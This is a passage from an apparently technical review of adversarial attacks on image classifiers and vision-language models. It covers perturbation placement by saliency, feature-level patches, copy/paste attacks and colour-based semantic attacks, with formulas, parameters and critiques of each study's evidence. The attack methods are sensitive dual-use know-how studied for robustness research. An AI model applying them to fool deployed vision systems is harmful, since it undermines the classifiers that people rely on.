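Each P_r is a colour image of r by r pixels, which the method enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. The 1 × 1 component corresponds to c in the four-pixel example, with one value per colour channel shared by all 50,176 pixels. In the first step of plain gradient ascent, this component alone would change the average brightness 50,176 times as much as the finest component alone. The components in between give a smaller boost to patterns of intermediate size.

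The objective comes from CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers (embeddings) and gives matching pairs similar lists. If f(I) is the image's embedding and u the embedding of a text such as "a volcanic eruption in Iceland", the score is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(f(I), u). The method adjusts all the components at once, along the gradient

$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial\,\text{score}_i\big(\text{augment}_j(I)\big)}{\partial(P_1,\dots,P_{224})}$$

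where i runs over three CLIP models and j over 32 randomly altered copies of the image. Each copy is shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction and has random noise added. Fort and Whitaker take 100 steps, which need only seconds on a single graphics processor, and they train no image generator.

Their ablation consists of three pictures. Optimising the pixels directly gives noise-like patterns. Adding the random alterations and the extra models gives some structure but no coherent scene, and then adding the multi-resolution sum gives a clear image. They say that neither the sum nor the random alterations are enough alone, but the ablation doesn't show the sum on its own. It also has no scores or human ratings to measure the effect.

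Power in the generated image that Fort and Whitaker analysed falls roughly as 1/f², as it does in photographs, but a cloud-like image made from random phases would show the same falloff. They acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the sum suppresses noise so effectively. The four-pixel calculation partly explains it, but covers only the direction of each step. The finest component can still represent any image, including static.

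Some of the quality also comes from the prompts. Optimising an image with CLIP tends to produce the name of the requested subject in letters, so Fort and Whitaker subtract a weighted score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage this.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) describe Direct Ascent Synthesis as essentially an adversarial attack, because it adds an optimised perturbation to a base image. They started with plain grey images and optimised them to match the internal representations of words in Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images. Given that each picture showed an animal, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals in the images made from the first layer. But they acknowledge that people would not easily recognise many of the images GPT-5 recognised, so features that transfer to another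 model may not be visible to people.

When the method works well, the result may not be adversarial. A successful run for "volcano" produces a picture that both people and the model recognise as a volcano. Fort and Whitaker also added a volcano to the background of a road photograph, and a model that then reports a volcano is correct. The more clearly a perturbation shows the target class, the more likely it is to change the correct answer. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the perturbation faint, or by adding something that raises the target's score but looks to people like a different object.

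### Keeping the perturbation faint

The attack that Zhu and Cangelosi propose takes the first route. It maximises the target's logit, penalises the total variation of the perturbation and limits the change to each pixel value:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\; f_t(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x - x_{\text{orig}})$$

$$\mathcal{C} = \{x\in[0,1]^{H\times W\times 3} : \|x-x_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

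The penalty applies only to the difference from the original, so it does not penalise the photograph's own edges. The attack enforces its limits by projection, as PGD does, and works directly on pixels instead of the Fourier form that the same paper uses for its visualisations.

Zhu and Cangelosi ran 30 steps with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001. The limit ε was 0.01 for ResNet50V2 and 0.05 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They show three photographs, in which a ladybird is classified as a "monarch butterfly", a monarch butterfly as a "pineapple" and a pineapple as a "ladybird". Magnified ten times, the perturbations for the transformer show a grid-like pattern, which isn't a recognisable feature of a butterfly. The pattern may arise because this network cuts its input into square patches.

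Zhu and Cangelosi report no success rate, and three photographs are too few to establish one. They also include neither a test on viewers nor a comparison with λ = 0. The penalty may also have been weak. Suppose TV adds up the absolute differences between horizontally and vertically neighbouring pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A perturbation that flips between +0.01 and −0.01 at every pixel, the worst case under the ResNet limit, would then lower the objective by only about 0.6. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the transformer's larger limit to greater robustness or a different kind of sensitivity, but supporting this would require success rates for both networks over a range of limits. The examples show that the ascent can produce structured perturbations within an L-infinity limit, but not that people find the images natural or that the perturbations survive changes better than ordinary ones.

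In *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations*, Karagounis (2024) tested a related idea by training a generator to produce, for each ImageNet class, one image that VGG16, an older network, would assign to that class. He then added faint copies of these images to 1,000 photographs. When pixel values changed by at most 10 out of 255, the label changed in about 30% of cases, and when the limit was 35, it changed in about 94.5%. The same class image works on many photographs, whereas an ordinary perturbation made for one photograph may not work on others. But 35 is more than four times the common limit of 8, and Karagounis did not test whether viewers notice changes that large.

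### A baseball on a whale

The other route is to find an object that the network associates with the target class but people don't. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found such objects by mapping what a network responds to. They passed a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at one random position in each. They then used an algorithm to arrange the records on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the records in each cell and used activation maximisation to draw an image that would produce that average. They also estimated how much each cell contributes to each class score.

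Comparing two classes on such a map shows which features separate them. In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one feature that favoured the shark looked like a shark's teeth and pink inner mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the label became "baseball". A feature that separated scuba divers from snorkellers looked like an air tank but contributed most strongly to "steam locomotive". They also tried adding noodles to a frying pan to change its label to "wok", but the effect was weaker.

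They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five images, or about half when Carter and colleagues chose the best corner and size for each image. As a control, they pasted patches of random noise to check that the objects weren't merely covering up the whale. These results come from one network and from comparisons that had already looked promising. Carter and colleagues stress that many other comparisons reveal no such patch, and that patches optimised pixel by pixel work much more reliably.

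### Patches from an image generator

Carter and colleagues needed a person to study the map and think of a baseball. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, automated more of the search. They used BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and optimised a change δ to its internal activations instead of to pixels. The generator's output then becomes a square patch covering a sixteenth of the photograph. In other versions the attack alters part of a wholly generated image, or cuts an irregular shape out of one. Their loss is

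$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[ L_{\text{CE}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

The function A produces the attacked image from a source image x, a random transformation t and a random position l. C is the network under attack, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when C confidently gives the target label. Since the attacker does not control x, t or l, the patch has to work on many photographs, in any position and after blurring, rotation or a change of colour.

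The second term contains a smoothness penalty and three disguise terms:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(a) + \lambda_2\,\ell_D(p) + \lambda_3\,H\big(C'(p)\big) - \lambda_4\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(C'(p),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)$$

Here a is the attacked image and p is the patch on its own. The loss ℓ_D in the λ₂ term is high when D, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies the patch as fake. The λ₃ term penalises the uncertainty (the entropy H) of a second classifier C′, so that the patch looks like some definite object. The λ₄ term has a minus sign, so it rewards a patch that C′ does not classify as the target, and the optimisation determines which other object the patch resembles.

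Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of their method, from the full version to an ordinary pixel patch made without the generator or the disguise terms. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the attacked network did not label as the target when shown alone, then measured its average confidence in the target with each patch inserted into 100 photographs. The pixel patches were the least effective and among the least often disguised. Real pictures of the target class, shrunk to the same size, gave an average confidence of only 0.0024, so the patches did more than display a small copy of the target.

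This counts as a disguise only by the network's own classification. Casper and colleagues estimated how realistic the patches look from another network's confidence and their own impressions, without a panel of viewers. The disguise is doubtful in one of their examples, a patch meant to produce "pufferfish". It clearly shows a crane at full size, but its colouring resembles a pufferfish, and the crane may be harder to see once the patch is small.

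The physical test used the ten best of 100 patches generated with all the disguise terms. Each was printed and photographed beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. Average confidence in the target was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The best patches can therefore still work when printed, but the results vary widely, and because only the ten best were tested, the average is a poor guide to how a typical patch would perform.

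Even a patch with an obvious feature may work because of fine detail that nobody notices. To check, Casper and colleagues looked for features that the patches shared, then pasted ordinary photographs of similar objects into images. Patches that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original as a bee with 55% confidence and the new image as a fly with 97% confidence. An ordinary photograph of a traffic light cannot contain noise optimised against this network, so the visible object, or something that comes with any photograph of it, must have caused the change.

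Plain activation maximisation probably wouldn't have revealed this. When Casper and colleagues maximised the "fly" score from scratch, they saw little that resembled a traffic light. The coloured circles appeared only when they optimised the patch on pictures of bees. Presumably a bee already has most of the features the network uses to recognise a fly, so the patch only has to add the rest.

### How often pasted objects work

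The bee is a selected example. For each pair of classes, Casper and colleagues show the six photographs out of 50 in which confidence in the target rose most, and they describe the test as a proof of concept. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) gives a better idea of how common such cases are, because the search no longer involves a person.

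The SNAFUE method first makes generator-based patches for a pair of classes, the original and the target. It then searches 265,457 ordinary pictures for those whose activations near the end of the attacked network, ResNet18, are most similar to the patches' activations. It discards any picture for which the network ranks the target among its ten most likely labels, tests 300 of the rest on 50 photographs of the original class and keeps the best ten. Each pasted picture covers about 15% of the photograph. The success rate is the share of photographs that receive the target label with the patch, minus the share that receive it without the patch.

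For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers tried to make the network mistake its images for each of the five classes that the network most often confused with that class. Of the 50,000 pictures that SNAFUE selected, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. At least one picture reached that rate for 963 of the 5,000 class pairs (19.3%). As a control, the researchers cut patches from photographs of the target class itself and screened them the same way, and 10.4% of these reached the 50% rate. Selected pictures of other things worked about two-thirds as often as pictures of the target. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because the same photographs apparently served for both selection and scoring, as ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class.

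Many of the successful combinations are easy to describe. Pasting cats onto pictures of envelopes made the network label them "carton", and pasting small children onto tandem bicycles made it label them "tricycle". This suggests that the training photographs of cartons often included cats and those of tricycles often included children. Black-and-white birds produced the label "killer whale", more likely because the network represents the two patterns similarly. Less impressively, some hippopotamuses were labelled "Indian elephant" because the pasted pictures showed African elephants, which had passed the filter.

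The method nearly always fails between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of the 1,000 selected pictures succeeded on at least half of the photographs, whereas the generated patches usually succeeded on more than half. This gap may mean that the picture collection lacked the right objects, that the search missed them, or that the generated patches owe much of their effect to details other than the features people can name.

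## Do the changes fall where the model looks or where people look?

A model and a person may rely on different parts of the same photograph. Model saliency is how much each region contributes to the model's output, according to an attribution method. Perceptual salience is how strongly a region draws human attention. To get the largest effect from the smallest change, an attacker should alter regions with high model saliency, but to avoid suspicion, the attacker should leave regions with high perceptual salience unchanged. These aims conflict in many photographs because the main object both determines the label and draws people's attention.

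Many researchers find the model's regions with class activation mapping (CAM), which gives each position (i, j) a value for class c:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^{c}\, A_k(i,j)$$

Here A_k(i, j) is how strongly the k-th feature detector in the network's last convolutional layer responds at that position, and w_k^c is that detector's weight for class c. If a detector for fur responds in the top left corner and has a large weight for "dog", the map for "dog" is bright there. In the networks for which CAM was designed, the class score is the average of the map plus a constant, so the map shows exactly how much each position contributes to the score. Grad-CAM extends the method to other networks by setting each detector's weight to the average gradient of the class score with respect to that detector's responses. Both maps are coarse, because the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50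 has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 image.

### Attacks that follow the model's features

Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, 2019) attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with four targeted methods to find out what each part of a perturbation does. They divided each image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and measured how much this raised the true class's logit (d₀) and lowered the target's (d_t). They classed a square as mainly promoting the target if d_t was more than twice d₀, and as mainly suppressing the true class if d₀ was more than twice d_t.

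When the attack made the model label a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog", the squares on the dog's face mainly suppressed "Japanese spaniel". The squares that promoted "bullfrog" lay where the class activation map (CAM) for that label was bright, and they moved when the target became "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer". To measure how well a perturbation matched a map, Xu and colleagues divided its L2 length within the map's brightest 30% by its total L2 length. An evenly spread perturbation would score √0.3, or about 0.55. The score was lowest for an iterated sign attack, which changes nearly every pixel, and highest for an attack that penalises the number of pixel groups it changes.

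This match is partly built into the method, because Xu and colleagues computed the target's map on the attacked image. A targeted attack raises activations that favour the target, so the map will tend to be bright wherever the attack did this. Their other experiments are more informative because they restricted where the attack could act. In one, they discarded the least influential squares, which together accounted for 30% of the measured influence, and ran the attack again on the rest. On a ResNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm, changed only 8% as many pixel values as before. It still succeeded every time, and its average L2 length rose only from 0.697 to 0.727.

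In the other experiment, they confined the attack to the brightest part of the true class's map. In their example, an image of a flatworm that the attack made the model classify as "knot", the largest distortion in any square rose from about 0.25 to 1.2 because the attack could no longer reach the places where it had promoted "knot". A targeted attack therefore needs to change the regions that could pass for the target as well as the object that the model recognises.

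Attribution maps can be misleading on attacked images. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared maps for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 before and after two attacks. PGD changed the predicted class but left the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class in roughly the same region, and it strongly distorted the map for the correct class. An attack that changed only a few pixels drew the map towards those pixels or pushed it away from them. The evidence is example pictures, without measurements. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attack fooled a network and kept the map for its predicted class intact, though they suspect that hiding the change from the maps of both classes would be harder. An ordinary-looking map is therefore poor evidence that an image is unaltered. Attackers who use a map to choose where to alter an image can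 avoid this problem by computing the map on the original photograph.

### One perturbation for many photographs

A perturbation made for one photograph partly reflects that photograph's peculiarities. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) instead computed a single perturbation that pushes many unrelated photographs towards the same label. They drew 256 random ImageNet photographs, followed the gradient averaged over batches of 32, and limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 10. They stopped when the target label's average probability reached 0.8. They gave a chosen "seed" image extra weight in the average, and changing the seed produced a different version of the pattern.

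To refine the perturbation, they then passed it alone through the network's convolutional layers and averaged the resulting activations into a map. They set the perturbation to zero where the map was weak and multiplied it by five where the map was strong. They then resumed the ascent, repeating the refinement every 50 steps, up to 300 steps.

This is activation maximisation with a filter that favours regions the deeper layers respond to. On VGG-16 it produced shapes that resemble parts of the target, such as nails or centipedes, and three other standard networks gave similar results. Jalwana and colleagues argue that this weakens the claim that standard networks rely on features that make no sense to people. Their pictures do show that averaging over many images brings out some recognisable structure in such networks' gradients. But the filter removes everything outside the regions with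 strong responses, so the pictures don't show how much of an ordinary attack's effect comes from recognisable structure. Jalwana and colleagues also didn't ask viewers who hadn't seen the labels to name the patterns.

The refinement map describes only the perturbation, so its features need not fall on the object in any photograph. When Jalwana and colleagues covered the same 64 by 64 area of every photograph with a uniform colour, the centipede features gathered on or near that area. They explain that the gradients from different photographs agree there and reinforce one another. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues later extended this work in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021). They used one perturbation to make a model label a whole class, such as ostriches, "German shepherd" while limiting the effect on other classes. These perturbations also contained regular geometric patterns.

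### Limits on features instead of pixels

An attack can also follow a photograph's own content by limiting how far the network's internal activations may move. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, call their version D2B. They first record how each neuron in a chosen layer responds to the training images. Let C_i(y) be the share of those images on which neuron i's activation is at most y. If the activation on the original photograph is y_i, the attacked image should keep it within

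$$\Big[\,C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-\epsilon,\,0)\big),\;\; C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+\epsilon,\,1)\big)\Big]$$

With ε = 0.1, a neuron at its median can move between its 40th and 60th percentiles. If its activations follow a bell curve, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation up or down. A neuron two standard deviations above its mean can fall by 0.84 standard deviations and rise without limit. The rule therefore allows the largest changes in neurons that already respond unusually strongly or weakly. This may be why the perturbations mostly strengthen or weaken shapes and textures already in the picture. In one example, the changes are concentrated on a dog and leave the background largely unchanged.

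The attack still changes pixels by following a gradient. It enforces the limits with a penalty that rises steeply as an activation approaches the edge of its range. Xu, Tao and Zhang take the limits from a reference network, which need not be the network under attack, and choose a layer whose activations roughly follow a bell curve.

In the study, 252 people judged images made with 37 settings of eight attacks. Each setting had 100 pairs of an original and an altered image. Three people saw each pair for five seconds and chose the image that looked unreal. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

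On an adversarially trained ResNet-152, a strong D2B setting removed the true label from the top five predictions for 97% of images, and viewers took its images for the real ones 36% of the time. Ordinary iterated noise with a similar score from viewers succeeded on only 37% of images. An attack on colour and texture succeeded almost every time, but viewers picked its images only 4% of the time. D2B clearly offered the best compromise on this network, but on a normally trained ResNet-50, ordinary noise did about as well in both confidence and viewers' judgements.

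Xu, Tao and Zhang conclude that people cannot easily distinguish the strong D2B images from the originals in a short time. This conclusion is generous, since viewers still picked out the altered image in 64% of pairs. The study also does not show that placement caused the advantage over noise, because D2B changes the size and shape of the perturbation as well. On the ResNet-152, the average L2 length of the D2B perturbation at this setting was 21.8, compared with 14.5 for a noise attack that succeeded on 58% of images.

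### Attacks that spare the main object

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, do the opposite and protect the regions that the model uses to recognise the correct class. They compute a Grad-CAM map for that class on the original photograph and scale it to a mask m with values from 0 to 1. A diffusion model then builds a new image from noise. After each denoising step, a short PGD attack pushes the image towards an error, and the method mixes the result with a copy of the original that contains a matching amount of noise:

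$$x_{t-1} = m\odot x^{\text{obj}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot \hat{x}_{t-1}$$

Here x^obj is the noisy original, x̂ is the attacked image, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication by the mask. The combined image keeps the original where the mask m is 1, while the diffusion model and the attack determine the content where m is 0. Later denoising steps remove the parts of the perturbation that look like noise, so the remaining changes are more likely to resemble background shapes and textures.

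Chen and colleagues compared AdvDiffuser with two versions of the method that won the 2021 competition for unrestricted attacks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for an adversarially trained network that keeps 38.1% accuracy against pixel noise with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. SSIM measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical images. Lower LPIPS and FID scores are better.

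| Attack | Accuracy left | LPIPS | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 26.7 |
| Competition winner, pixel version | 2.5% | 0.24 | 0.80 | 49.5 |
| Competition winner, feature version | 5.5% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 69.4 |

AdvDiffuser was stronger and closer to the originals. But the comparison varies both the image generator and the placement of the changes, so it can't show how much the mask contributes. Viewers also didn't judge how similar the images looked, and protecting part of the original tends to improve the similarity scores.

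Another weakness of the mask is that it uses model saliency as a substitute for the object that people care about. If a classifier recognises sharks mainly by the open water around them, the Grad-CAM mask will protect the water and let the attack alter the shark. The method therefore preserves the main object most reliably when the classifier already relies on that object.

Chen and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on AdvDiffuser images made from photographs. One such network kept 35.6% accuracy against an attack limited by LPIPS, while a network trained on L2 noise kept 0.0%. The AdvDiffuser-trained network was less accurate than the noise-trained one against L-infinity noise of 8/255 (8.0% vs. 33.4%) and on clean images (81.8% vs. 90.2%).

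Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, base the placement on human attention instead. They draw on a theory from cognitive science that regions unlike their surroundings catch a viewer's gaze. DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people will look, gives each pixel a share of the predicted gaze. Pixels above the midpoint between the lowest and highest values form the foreground, and the rest form the background. For a dataset with outlined objects, Tong and colleagues use the outlines instead. Their attack then solves

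$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big) + \lambda\, S(x+\delta) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_F\|\le\epsilon_F,\;\; \|\delta_B\|\le\epsilon_B$$

where h is the classifier, and δ_F and δ_B are the foreground and background parts of the perturbation. The background limit ε_B is much larger than ε_F. S is the share of predicted gaze that falls on the foreground of the attacked image, so a larger λ discourages changes that would draw the eye to the background.

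The main experiments used ten ImageNet classes, with L2 limits of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. Under attack, a network adversarially trained on PGD noise with an L2 limit of 2 was less than 10% accurate. The foreground usually covered 50–60% of the image but received more than 90% of the predicted gaze in most cases, even after the attack. Raising λ moderately increased this share without making the attack much weaker.

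The attack's strength is unsurprising because its background limit is ten times the limit used to train the network. If the background covers half of a 224 by 224 image, an L2 length of 20 corresponds to a typical change of about 19/255 per pixel value, more than twice the common L-infinity limit of 8/255. Showing that the background is an especially good place to attack would require comparing perturbations of equal total size.

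The evidence on viewers' suspicion is also indirect, because Tong and colleagues use DeepGaze II both to guide the attack and to judge the result. DeepGaze II is itself a neural network, so an attack that follows its gradient might raise the score without changing where people look. Viewers may also notice grain in a region they didn't look at first.

Tong and colleagues' defence, AT-Dual, replaces PGD in adversarial training with their own attack, using the same two limits and λ = 0. It separates foreground from background only during training, so an attacker can't defeat it by interfering with that step later. AT-Dual was up to 40 percentage points more accurate than PGD training under the two-limit attack and about 20 points more accurate under ordinary L2 noise with limits above 3, but slightly less accurate on clean images. Its gradients had sharper object edges and less noise in the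 background, which suggests that the network had learned to rely less on the background. The test set had only 100 images, so small differences are unreliable, and some of the gain may come from training on larger perturbations.

### Tests that change only the placement

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, kept the budget fixed and changed how the attack distributed it across the image. They limited the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, so that the average change was at most 4/255. They also capped the change to each pixel value at about 12/255, so the attack could not concentrate the whole budget in a few pixels. They then computed the gradient of the true class's logit on the original image and rewarded the attack for making changes where this gradient was larger than average. The attack could still make changes elsewhere, and the same limits applied across the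 image.

Across ten adversarially robust combinations of model and dataset, guidance raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of three comparable attacks. The three attacks put only 10.6–11.3% of their total change into the most important tenth of the image, hardly more than the 10% that an even spread would put there. The guided attack put 19–30% there. The controls in the next table separate the effect of choosing the right places from the effect of distributing the change unevenly.

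| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Importance map, randomly rearranged | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Importance map, reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Importance map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

Even a random map helped, so some of the gain comes from concentrating the budget anywhere. Placing it correctly added another 5.4 to 9.7 points, or 57% to 69% of the total gain. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6%, then fell to 14.7% when stronger guidance concentrated the budget too much. Shirian and Vadaei report that an attack specialised for L1 limits remained stronger than theirs.

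The effect was much smaller in a test on models that caption images. Kwak, Cao and colleagues used an open model's attention map, which estimates how strongly the model relies on each image patch when it writes a caption (*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026). They built the perturbation region by region, with CLIP models as surrogates and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. An attack succeeded if another language model judged the attacked model's caption similar enough to a text the attacker had chosen.

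On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded 49% of the time when it changed high-attention regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with low-attention regions. On Qwen3.8 27B, the corresponding rates were 47%, 45% and 43%. If each rate comes from the study's full set of 1,000 images, its standard error is about 1.6 points, so these gaps are weak evidence that placement matters. The order of the changes had a larger effect. With the same high-attention regions and the same number of updates, the attack averaged 49% success across four models when it moved from the strongest regions to broader ones, and 40% when it went in reverse.

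Neither experiment shows that concentrating changes in salient regions makes an image look more natural. Shirian and Vadaei's guided attack caused more perceptual distortion than the attacks it beat, even on images where both attacks fooled the model. Kwak and colleagues' images scored better than those of rival attacks on all six quality measures, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.197 against 0.228 for the best rival. But their method also used less of the permitted change, and it differed from the rivals in more than placement. Both studies used automatic measures of visibility.

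Where people look is also only one factor in how visible a change is. *VIP* (2025), a study of attacks that hide image content from vision-language models, found that visibility depends heavily on local texture and that changes stand out most in flat, uniform regions. Chen and colleagues likewise observed that noise from the pixel version of the competition winner was easy to see in the sky. *IAP* (2025) positions an adversarial patch by looking for a place where the model is vulnerable and the surroundings can hide a large change. A patterned carpet may therefore be a better place for an attack than a clear sky, even if both are in the background.

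## How can a change of colour, shape or weather fool a classifier?

Photo-editing software can change the colours of a whole picture with one slider. Instead of choosing every pixel value separately, an attacker can search over the positions of such sliders. The sliders are the parameters of a semantic transformation, which changes a meaningful property of an image, such as its hue, lighting or background. If T is the transformation and ω its settings, the attacker looks for

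$$\omega\in\Omega \quad\text{such that}\quad f\big(T_\omega(x)\big)\neq y$$

where f is the classifier, x the original image, y its correct label and Ω the set of permitted settings. The limits on Ω replace the limit on pixel distance. Ideally, Ω contains only settings that give a plausible picture of the same object, but in practice the limits only approximate this.

If the picture changes smoothly with the settings, the attacker can still use gradients:

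$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_k}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \omega_k}$$

The first factor is the input gradient that PGD uses, and the second is how strongly setting k affects pixel value i of the altered image x′. The gradient for a setting that affects the whole image sums contributions from every pixel value, so much of the noise in the input gradient cancels out. When there are only a few settings, an attacker can also try many combinations instead of using gradients.

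### Two numbers for a whole image

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used a transformation with just two settings. They describe each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue levels). The attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation:

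$$x'_H=(x_H+\delta_H)\bmod 1,\qquad x'_S=\text{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x'_V=x_V$$

Moving the hue of a red pixel with levels (200, 50, 50), on a scale from 0 to 255, a third of the way round the colour wheel gives (50, 200, 50), a green with the same saturation and the same value of 200. The red level falls by 150 and the green level rises by as much, so the L-infinity change is 150/255, almost 19 times a budget of 8/255. If the whole 224 by 224 image were this red, the change would have an L2 length of about 186, compared with at most 12.2 for PGD at that budget.

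Colours with the same value can differ in brightness to the eye. Older television standards calculate brightness by weighting red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, and by that measure the pixel's brightness rises from about 95 to 138. This is one reason later attacks mostly use the Lab colour space, in which colours an equal distance apart look about equally different to people. L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow.

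Hosseini and Poovendran try up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts per image. The hue shift can take any value from the start, but the range of saturation shifts widens with each trial, so the attack tries milder changes first. It needs only the model's predicted label. On CIFAR-10, it cut the accuracy of VGG16 from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. Under the attack, an image counts as misclassified if any of its recolourings fools the network. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images. A VGG16 also trained on randomly recoloured images kept 69.1% accuracy under the attack.

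An attacker who can only shift the hue and saturation of a whole image has little control over which wrong label appears. When Hosseini and Poovendran tried to produce particular labels, they succeeded 35.4% of the time, so they could reach about three of the nine wrong labels for a typical image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* reports that the same attack produced the target label only 1.2% of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

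Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack by citing the "shape bias" in human vision, the tendency to name objects by their shape more than their colour. This justification is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes include frogs, ships and trucks. It is less safe for ImageNet, where a large enough hue shift can change the correct answer, because there are separate classes for red foxes and grey foxes, and one for Granny Smith apples.

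### Colours that suit the object

A hue shift that turns a wall green may also turn a face green. To avoid this, *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) first divides the picture into regions with a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as wall, sky, person and so on. It then leaves people unchanged, restricts the colours of vegetation, water and sky, and allows any colour elsewhere.

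The attack keeps lightness (L) fixed and adds random shifts to the two colour channels, a and b. The shifts start small and grow with each trial until the label changes. At full strength, vegetation, sky and water must all end up on the green side of a, with vegetation on the yellow side of b and sky and water on the blue side. These rules are based on the colours people chose for grey objects, and they fit typical scenes better than unusual ones. A red sunset, for example, can only move towards blue and green.

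The ColorFool attack changed ResNet-50's label for 91.7% of ImageNet photographs. The same recoloured images changed the label of ResNet-18, a smaller network, 34.8% of the time, compared with 54.0% for images from an attack that shifts hue and saturation. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that the second attack can recolour the whole image, including the regions most informative for classification.

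Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a version without the rules for sensitive regions, and they describe its colours as unrealistic. Yet NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph, gave both versions an average score of 5.24 for the ResNet-50 attack, slightly above the 5.23 for the originals. NIMA evidently does not detect the kind of unnaturalness that the rules were meant to prevent.

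*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* presents a colour attack, cAdv, that replaces hand-written rules with a network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network receives the lightness channel, a few coloured dots as hints and a mask that marks where the dots are. The attack keeps the network fixed and adjusts the hints and the mask by backpropagating the victim classifier's gradient through it. The network has learned to produce smooth colours that stop at object boundaries, so the perturbation is usually smooth and stops there too.

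To decide which colours to keep, the method groups the picture's colours into eight clusters and measures the network's uncertainty about each one. Uncertainty is lower for a road, which is almost always grey, than for an umbrella, which could be any colour. The recommended version takes 50 hints from the four clusters with the least uncertainty to keep those regions close to their original colours. Taking hints from more clusters makes the result look more natural but weakens the attack on other models.

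When the researchers let the attack alter the colourising network itself, the colours became unrealistic but more informative. Targeting the class "golf cart" gave pictures a green tint, like the grass around most golf carts. Targeting "tench", a fish, turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the picture a tench although the car on the road was still clearly visible. These examples suggest that the classifier associates colours with classes.

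The paper also suggests that unfamiliar edges could cause the errors. In ordinary photographs, most changes of colour coincide with changes of lightness, so an attack that changes colour but not lightness creates edges that a classifier may never have seen in training. If this explanation is right, such edges should cause errors whether or not the colours suit the target class, but the examples do not show which of the two explanations is right.

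### Borrowing a palette

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, objected that earlier colour attacks stayed natural by giving up too much freedom. They built a library from ADE20K, a set of photographs with labelled regions, that holds 20 realistic colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object. The attack draws a distribution for each kind of object in the picture and blends them according to the area each one covers. It then changes the picture's colours to match the blend:

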